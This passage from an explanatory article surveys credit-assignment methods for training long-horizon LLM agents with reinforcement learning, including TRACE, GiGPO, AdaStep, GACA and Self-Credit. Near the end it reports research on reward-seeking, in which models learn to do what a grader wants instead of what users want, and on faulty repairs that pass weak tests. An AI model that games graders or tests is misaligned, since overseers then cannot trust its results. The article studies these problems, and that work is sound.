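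The successful episodes probably include the same good habits, so much of this undeserved blame cancels out, but the noise remains. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns, the signal about any one action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than with a single turn. The ±1 game also needs about 100 times as many episodes with 100 choices as with one. But Zhang points out that no fixed multiplier applies to every task. If one turn decides the result and the others hardly matter, that turn is much easier to find.

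A turn may also look like a mistake only because of what the agent found out later. Opening the unused file to see what it contained, for example, may have been reasonable. Zhang separates bad decisions from those made without the necessary information, and from sensible attempts to get information. Most credit assignment methods do not make this distinction.

### Progress toward a known answer

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents. After each tool call, it measures progress by how well a language model can predict the correct answer from the text so far. The model is a frozen copy of the agent from before training, so the measure does not change as the agent learns.

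For each point k in the episode, the program calculates the average log-probability that the frozen model gives to the tokens of the correct answer. It reverses the sign and adds 0.1 to get a distance d_k, which shrinks as the answer becomes easier to predict. The credit for the next tool call is

δ_k = log(d_k / d_{k+1})

Suppose a long search starts at a distance of 5.0. The agent searches for a name and gets a list of links, which leaves the distance at 5.0. It opens a useful page (2.5), then an irrelevant one (3.0), and then finds a passage that nearly answers the question (1.0). The credits are 0, +0.69, −0.18 and +1.10. Their sum is log 5, or 1.61, which depends only on the starting and final distances, so the agent can't collect extra credit by repeating itself. These are TD errors like Sutton's, with the frozen model in place of a learned critic.

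The search got no credit, although the agent needed it to find the useful page. Tao and colleagues therefore average each credit with the next two, giving later ones less weight:

(0 + 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.64 × 0.18) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = +0.18

The program multiplies this turn credit by 0.2 and adds it to the GRPO advantage. If the episode fails in a group where two of eight succeed, the search gets a total of −0.58 + 0.2 × 0.18 = −0.54, so a useful turn is still penalized, though slightly less. The turn credit for the last three tool calls also includes a share of the final result. In this failed episode, that share more than cancels the credit for opening the useful page.

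Even so, the method improved results on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 after GRPO and 35.6 with turn credit added. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6. At both sizes, GRPO, which trains on the final result alone, accounted for about four-fifths of the total improvement.

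Looking further ahead did not always help. With the longest look-ahead tested, the smaller model scored only 28.9, perhaps because each turn then received credit for later turns that had little to do with it. Tao and colleagues ran training only once per setting, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. The method also needs a short answer known in advance. A bug can have many correct fixes spread over several files, so the probability of one particular fix may be a poor measure of progress.

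### Episodes that pass through the same state

GiGPO, published in 2025, needs several episodes that reach the same situation, but no known answer. It groups turns at which the agent saw exactly the same text, such as the same product page in a simulated shop, but may have acted differently. For each turn, it takes the discounted result that followed, subtracts the group's average, and adds the difference to the GRPO advantage.

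However, two episodes can reach the same page after different histories. For example, only one agent may have already checked a cheaper product. The same problem arose with Sutton's TD(0) when situations looked alike but had different futures. HGPO (2026) therefore also groups turns by what happened in the preceding steps.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects results for these methods and its own, GACA. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in a text-based world, with up to 50 steps each. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product. The table shows success rates for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

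| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO, updated software | 93.3% | 95.6% | 73.2% | 77.8% |
| HGPO, updated software | 94.9% | 96.0% | 78.1% | 79.3% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

The updated versions of GiGPO and HGPO had up to 30 steps per WebShop task, while the others had 15. The change of software and settings raised GiGPO's score on ALFWorld by about five to seven points. HGPO's grouping by history then added 1.6 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger one. Comparing HGPO with the original GiGPO results would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of better credit assignment.

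### When to trust local credit

Comparing episodes from the same state does not remove the effects of what the agent does afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop in which two episodes reach the same page and correctly choose the "three meat" flavour of a snack. One finishes the purchase in 8 steps. The other browses more pages and finishes in 23, so its discounted return is lower. GiGPO gives the same correct click +3.33 in the short episode and −1.51 in the long one.

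In a household task, the agent has to put a cooled pot on a stove. In four episodes of one group, it cleans the pot in a sink, which does not cool it. One of these episodes still succeeds. GiGPO gives the cleaning a credit of +4.13 in that episode and −0.74 in each of the other three, so a useless action receives an average credit of about +0.48.

AdaStep multiplies the local credit by a weight that depends on how much of the variation in results comes from the choice of action. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions, one that leads to success 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. The variance between the actions is 0.09 and the total variance of the results is 0.25, so the ideal weight is about 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. If the success rates were 55% and 45%, the weight would be only 0.01, because nearly all the variation would come from later events.

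In the examples, the two correct clicks now get +1.07 and +0.35. The cleaning gets +0.86 once and −0.56 three times, which averages −0.2. Wang and colleagues report improvements of up to 9.36 percentage points over GiGPO in tests with three models on three benchmarks. The program estimates the weight from episodes it already has, which added only about 1% to the time spent calculating credit.

GACA sets its weights by how unexpected the agent's own words were. It averages the surprise of each token (−log p) over a turn, then divides by the average for the episode. A turn with average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the same-state comparison and 25% from the final result. A turn at least twice as surprising as the average gets all of its credit from the comparison. This assumes that a model tends to write less predictable text when it has real alternatives, but an unusual phrase can be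 surprising without changing the action.

In tests with the smaller model on ALFWorld, GACA succeeded 96.9% of the time. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, and shuffling the surprise scores within each episode reduced success to 88.5%, which suggests that the scores help identify the turns where local credit is useful. Training with credit from the final result alone gave 85.9%, much higher than the 72.8% listed for GRPO in the table, so differences in training and testing again matter about as much as the credit method. The researchers trained only one model of each size and chose the ALFWorld version that did best on the validation tasks, which probably inflates the 96.9%. Halfway through training, that model succeeded 92.2% of the time.

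In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent helped assign its own credit. When its text grew too long, the agent wrote a summary and cited the earlier turns that provided important evidence. A program compared these citations with similar turns in other episodes of the same task. If the agent had cited a turn in at least two successful episodes and no failed ones, the program increased the turn's credit. If the agent had cited it only in failed episodes, the program increased the penalty, and if it had cited it in both kinds, the program made no adjustment. Without this check, an agent could collect extra credit by citing everything.

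On BrowseComp-Plus, the method beat the best alternative by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test had 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions. Yin and colleagues assume that turns contribute independently to the result, an assumption Minsky had distrusted. But in a search, the value of a query depends on whether the agent then opens the right page.

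### Restored states and a hidden coin

All these methods use episodes that happened to occur to estimate what a turn contributed. A direct test would return the agent to the same situation, make it take a different action and compare the results. Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between two actions if the restored state includes everything that affects the result. Both runs must also continue with the same policy, time limit, scoring method and rules for chance events.

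In the example of the wrong dates, a programmer could save a copy of the whole computer environment before turn 3, then run the agent from that copy 20 times after opening the correct file and 20 times after opening the unused one. If the agent succeeded 12 times with the correct file and 7 times with the unused one, the estimated difference in success rate would be 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.15. That estimate is still too uncertain to establish that the choice of file mattered, and judging this single decision might take more than 2,000 turns across the 40 runs.

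Labelling turns by running continuations, the method VinePPO uses for mathematics, is much harder to apply to agents. Restoring a software environment can take seconds or minutes, a website may have changed since the last visit, and a sent email can't be taken back. AgentPRM, a 2025 method, avoids most of this work by training a critic with TD learning. According to Zhang, AgentPRM reported using data eight times more efficiently than running continuations.

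Saved text is a poor substitute for a restored state. Zhang proves this with an example in which a fair coin decides what the agent does, but the log does not record the coin flip. Suppose the agent installs a program by method A on heads and method B on tails, and always succeeds. The table shows two possible worlds that would produce these logs, with 1 for success and bold for the results that actually occur.

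| Coin | World 1: A | World 1: B | World 2: A | World 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (agent chooses A) | **1** | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Tails (agent chooses B) | 1 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A is better by 0.5 on average in World 1, and B is better by 0.5 in World 2. Both worlds produce identical logs, in which each action occurs half the time and every episode succeeds. No calculation based only on the text, actions and results could therefore determine even whether A deserves positive or negative credit, however many logs it used. Restoring the situation after heads and trying B would show which world is the real one, because B fails there in World 1 and succeeds in World 2.

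This problem does not arise if the agent chooses at random with probabilities that depend only on the recorded text, because the hidden coin then does not affect its choice. It is more serious for recordings of people. An engineer may avoid a server because a colleague said it was broken, but the log will show only that the engineer used a different one. A program that learns from such recordings may draw the wrong conclusion no matter how many it has.

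Several methods from 2026 use a language model to describe how an episode would have gone after a different action, instead of rerunning the episode. Zhang regards the results as model predictions that researchers should check against real reruns before treating them as causal effects.

### The cost of labelling a long episode

Yin and colleagues say detailed supervision for agents is expensive to define and collect. Episode length gives a rough idea of the expense. An English text of 131,000 tokens has about 100,000 words and takes nearly seven hours to read. A labeller could skim much of an agent's log. At two minutes per turn and $50 an hour, an episode of 64 turns would take just over two hours and cost about $107. Labelling eight episodes for each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $850,000, which a large company could afford but most university groups could not.

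The labels would also be less reliable than in mathematics, where a mathematician can usually check a line of algebra on its own. The quality of a search query depends partly on what the search engine will return, and a labeller who already knows the result may judge the query too harshly or too generously.

The agent's behaviour also changes during training, and old labels may not cover the new situations it reaches. The smaller GACA model trained on 128 ALFWorld episodes per update for 300 updates, or 38,400 in total. At 20 turns each, that would be 768,000 turns, nearly as many as the steps OpenAI's labellers judged for PRM800K. The program calculated credit for all these turns without human help.

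Demonstrations are easier to budget for. If a programmer who earns $100 an hour needs four hours for a task, 500 recorded tasks would cost $200,000. The recordings would contain tens of thousands of decisions, and nobody would have to judge them one by one. But the recordings would rarely show how to recover from a mistake that only the agent makes, and the agent might depend on tools that a programmer would not use.

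Many developers train on demonstrations from a stronger model instead. *SWE-Master* describes running a model 3 to 12 times on each bug and filtering the episodes before training on them. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists three agents that started from the same open 32-billion-parameter model and learned with help from a stronger one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, their success rates rose from 14.3% to 40.2%, from 6.4% to 38.0% and from 7.0% to 20.6%. The differences between the agents suggest the choice of demonstrations and the software around the model matter a lot. The paper's own agent, also built on an open model, reached 39.0% after reinforcement learning on long episodes.

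Such demonstrations are easy to get only because somebody has already trained the stronger model, as with Stockfish's labels in chess. Outcome rewards need much less human work to begin with. For BrowseComp-Plus, Yin and colleagues trained on 747 questions with known answers, and nobody had to label the searches between question and answer.

### Habits that spread with success

When every turn in a successful episode gets the same credit, the agent also learns behavior that did not contribute to the success. Suppose a coding agent works carefully in half of its episodes and hastily in the other half, and succeeds in 60% of the careful episodes and 20% of the hasty ones. It also adds long comments to the code in 80% of careful episodes and 20% of hasty ones, although the comments have no effect on the tests. Episodes with long comments therefore succeed 52% of the time, and those without them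 28%.

As training makes careful work more common, the comments become more common too. If careful episodes rise from 50% to 60%, the habit rises from 50% to 56%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in a trait's average = covariance(w, trait) + average change in the trait itself

Here w is the probability of an episode after an update divided by its probability before. In the example, w is 1.2 for careful episodes and 0.8 for hasty ones. The covariance is 0.06, which equals the rise in the share of episodes with long comments. The last term is zero because an update doesn't change whether a given episode has long comments.

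Perfect turn-level credit would not prevent this rise, since it would also make careful work more common. But giving every turn equal credit adds random changes too. Suppose that two of eight episodes succeed and that four of the eight contain some harmless habit, unrelated to success or to the way the agent works. There is a 21% chance that both successes are among those four. The habit then gets a total credit of 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.3, as much as a decision that caused the success. It is equally likely to get −2.3, so over many tasks these changes tend to cancel. In a short training run they may not, and if the habit comes to appear in every episode, there are no longer any episodes without it for comparison.

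*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests the equation in a language model trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. The reward depended only on whether answers were correct, while the researchers tracked 15 patterns of activity in the twelfth layer. They trained only later layers, so the same text always produced the same activity in the twelfth, and any change in the average had to come from changes in which answers the model wrote. The patterns levelled off early, while accuracy kept improving. The answers were short, so the experiment does not show how far habits spread in episodes of 100 turns.

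In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues study more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes, and test it on several models and training setups. They hope to identify the pressures that make harmful traits more common, so that developers can change the training instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

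One prediction is that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training should favour reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what the grader wants and then does that. This strategy can help in every environment, while a trick for one kind of software test helps only on that kind of task. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which even a strategy that is very rare at first can come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

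This is hard to detect from results alone, because an agent can behave correctly for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right. Every successful episode included both running right and collecting the coin, so the reward could not distinguish between them.

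Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same test to Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect, so the effect may depend on the model or on how developers train it. Neither test varied the method of assigning credit, so they can't show whether turn-level credit would reduce reward-seeking.

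The reward for a result can also be incorrect. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites findings that many reported successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or leaked training data. If a faulty repair passes the tests, better credit assignment will only help the agent learn to produce it in less training time.

### Small models and short tasks

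Zhang writes that researchers have tested current credit assignment methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents often take 50 to 100. TRACE allowed up to 60 tool calls in training, which is closer to that length, but its questions all had short answers. The models in the TRACE, GACA and Self-Credit experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

Zhang also checked how 42 papers on credit assignment reported their experiments. Nearly all compared their method with one that gives every decision in an episode the same credit. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget in their comparisons, and only 10 repeated training to measure how much the results varied by chance. Half reported no measure of uncertainty.

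Zhang found no study showing whether a fixed computing budget is better used for more episodes with crude credit or fewer episodes with finer credit. Zhang expects finer credit to become more worthwhile as episodes get longer. That seems likely when finer credit adds almost no computing time, as in GACA, where it added 0.09 seconds to an update of about six minutes. It is less clear for methods that must rerun the environment.

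Other parts of training can matter more than the credit method. On BrowseComp, which uses the open web, the larger TRACE model scored 12.9, compared with 10.8 for GRPO. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent of about the same size, scored 43.4. Its lead over TRACE is about 15 times the gain from turn-level credit. Tongyi DeepResearch may have used different data and a different training process, so the comparison does not show that turn-level credit is unhelpful.

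Researchers at Microsoft and Meta worked on TRACE and Self-Credit, but they tested the methods on open models, so the results do not show how either company trains its own products. DeepSeek's account of training DeepSeek-R1 describes a large-scale run in which one advantage for each whole answer was enough, but that run trained the model on single answers, not on agent tasks with dozens of tool calls.

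Agents have nevertheless become much better at long tasks. Chen, Wang and Qu cite measurements in which the length of task that leading models can complete, defined as the time a person would need, has grown roughly exponentially. Part of the improvement may come from the software around the model, which stores notes, retries failed commands and divides up the work. They treat it as an open question how much the model and this software each contribute. They also warn that researchers may train and evaluate agents with the same idea of what counts as progress. If that idea is wrong, an agent could score better in both training and evaluation without getting better at the task.
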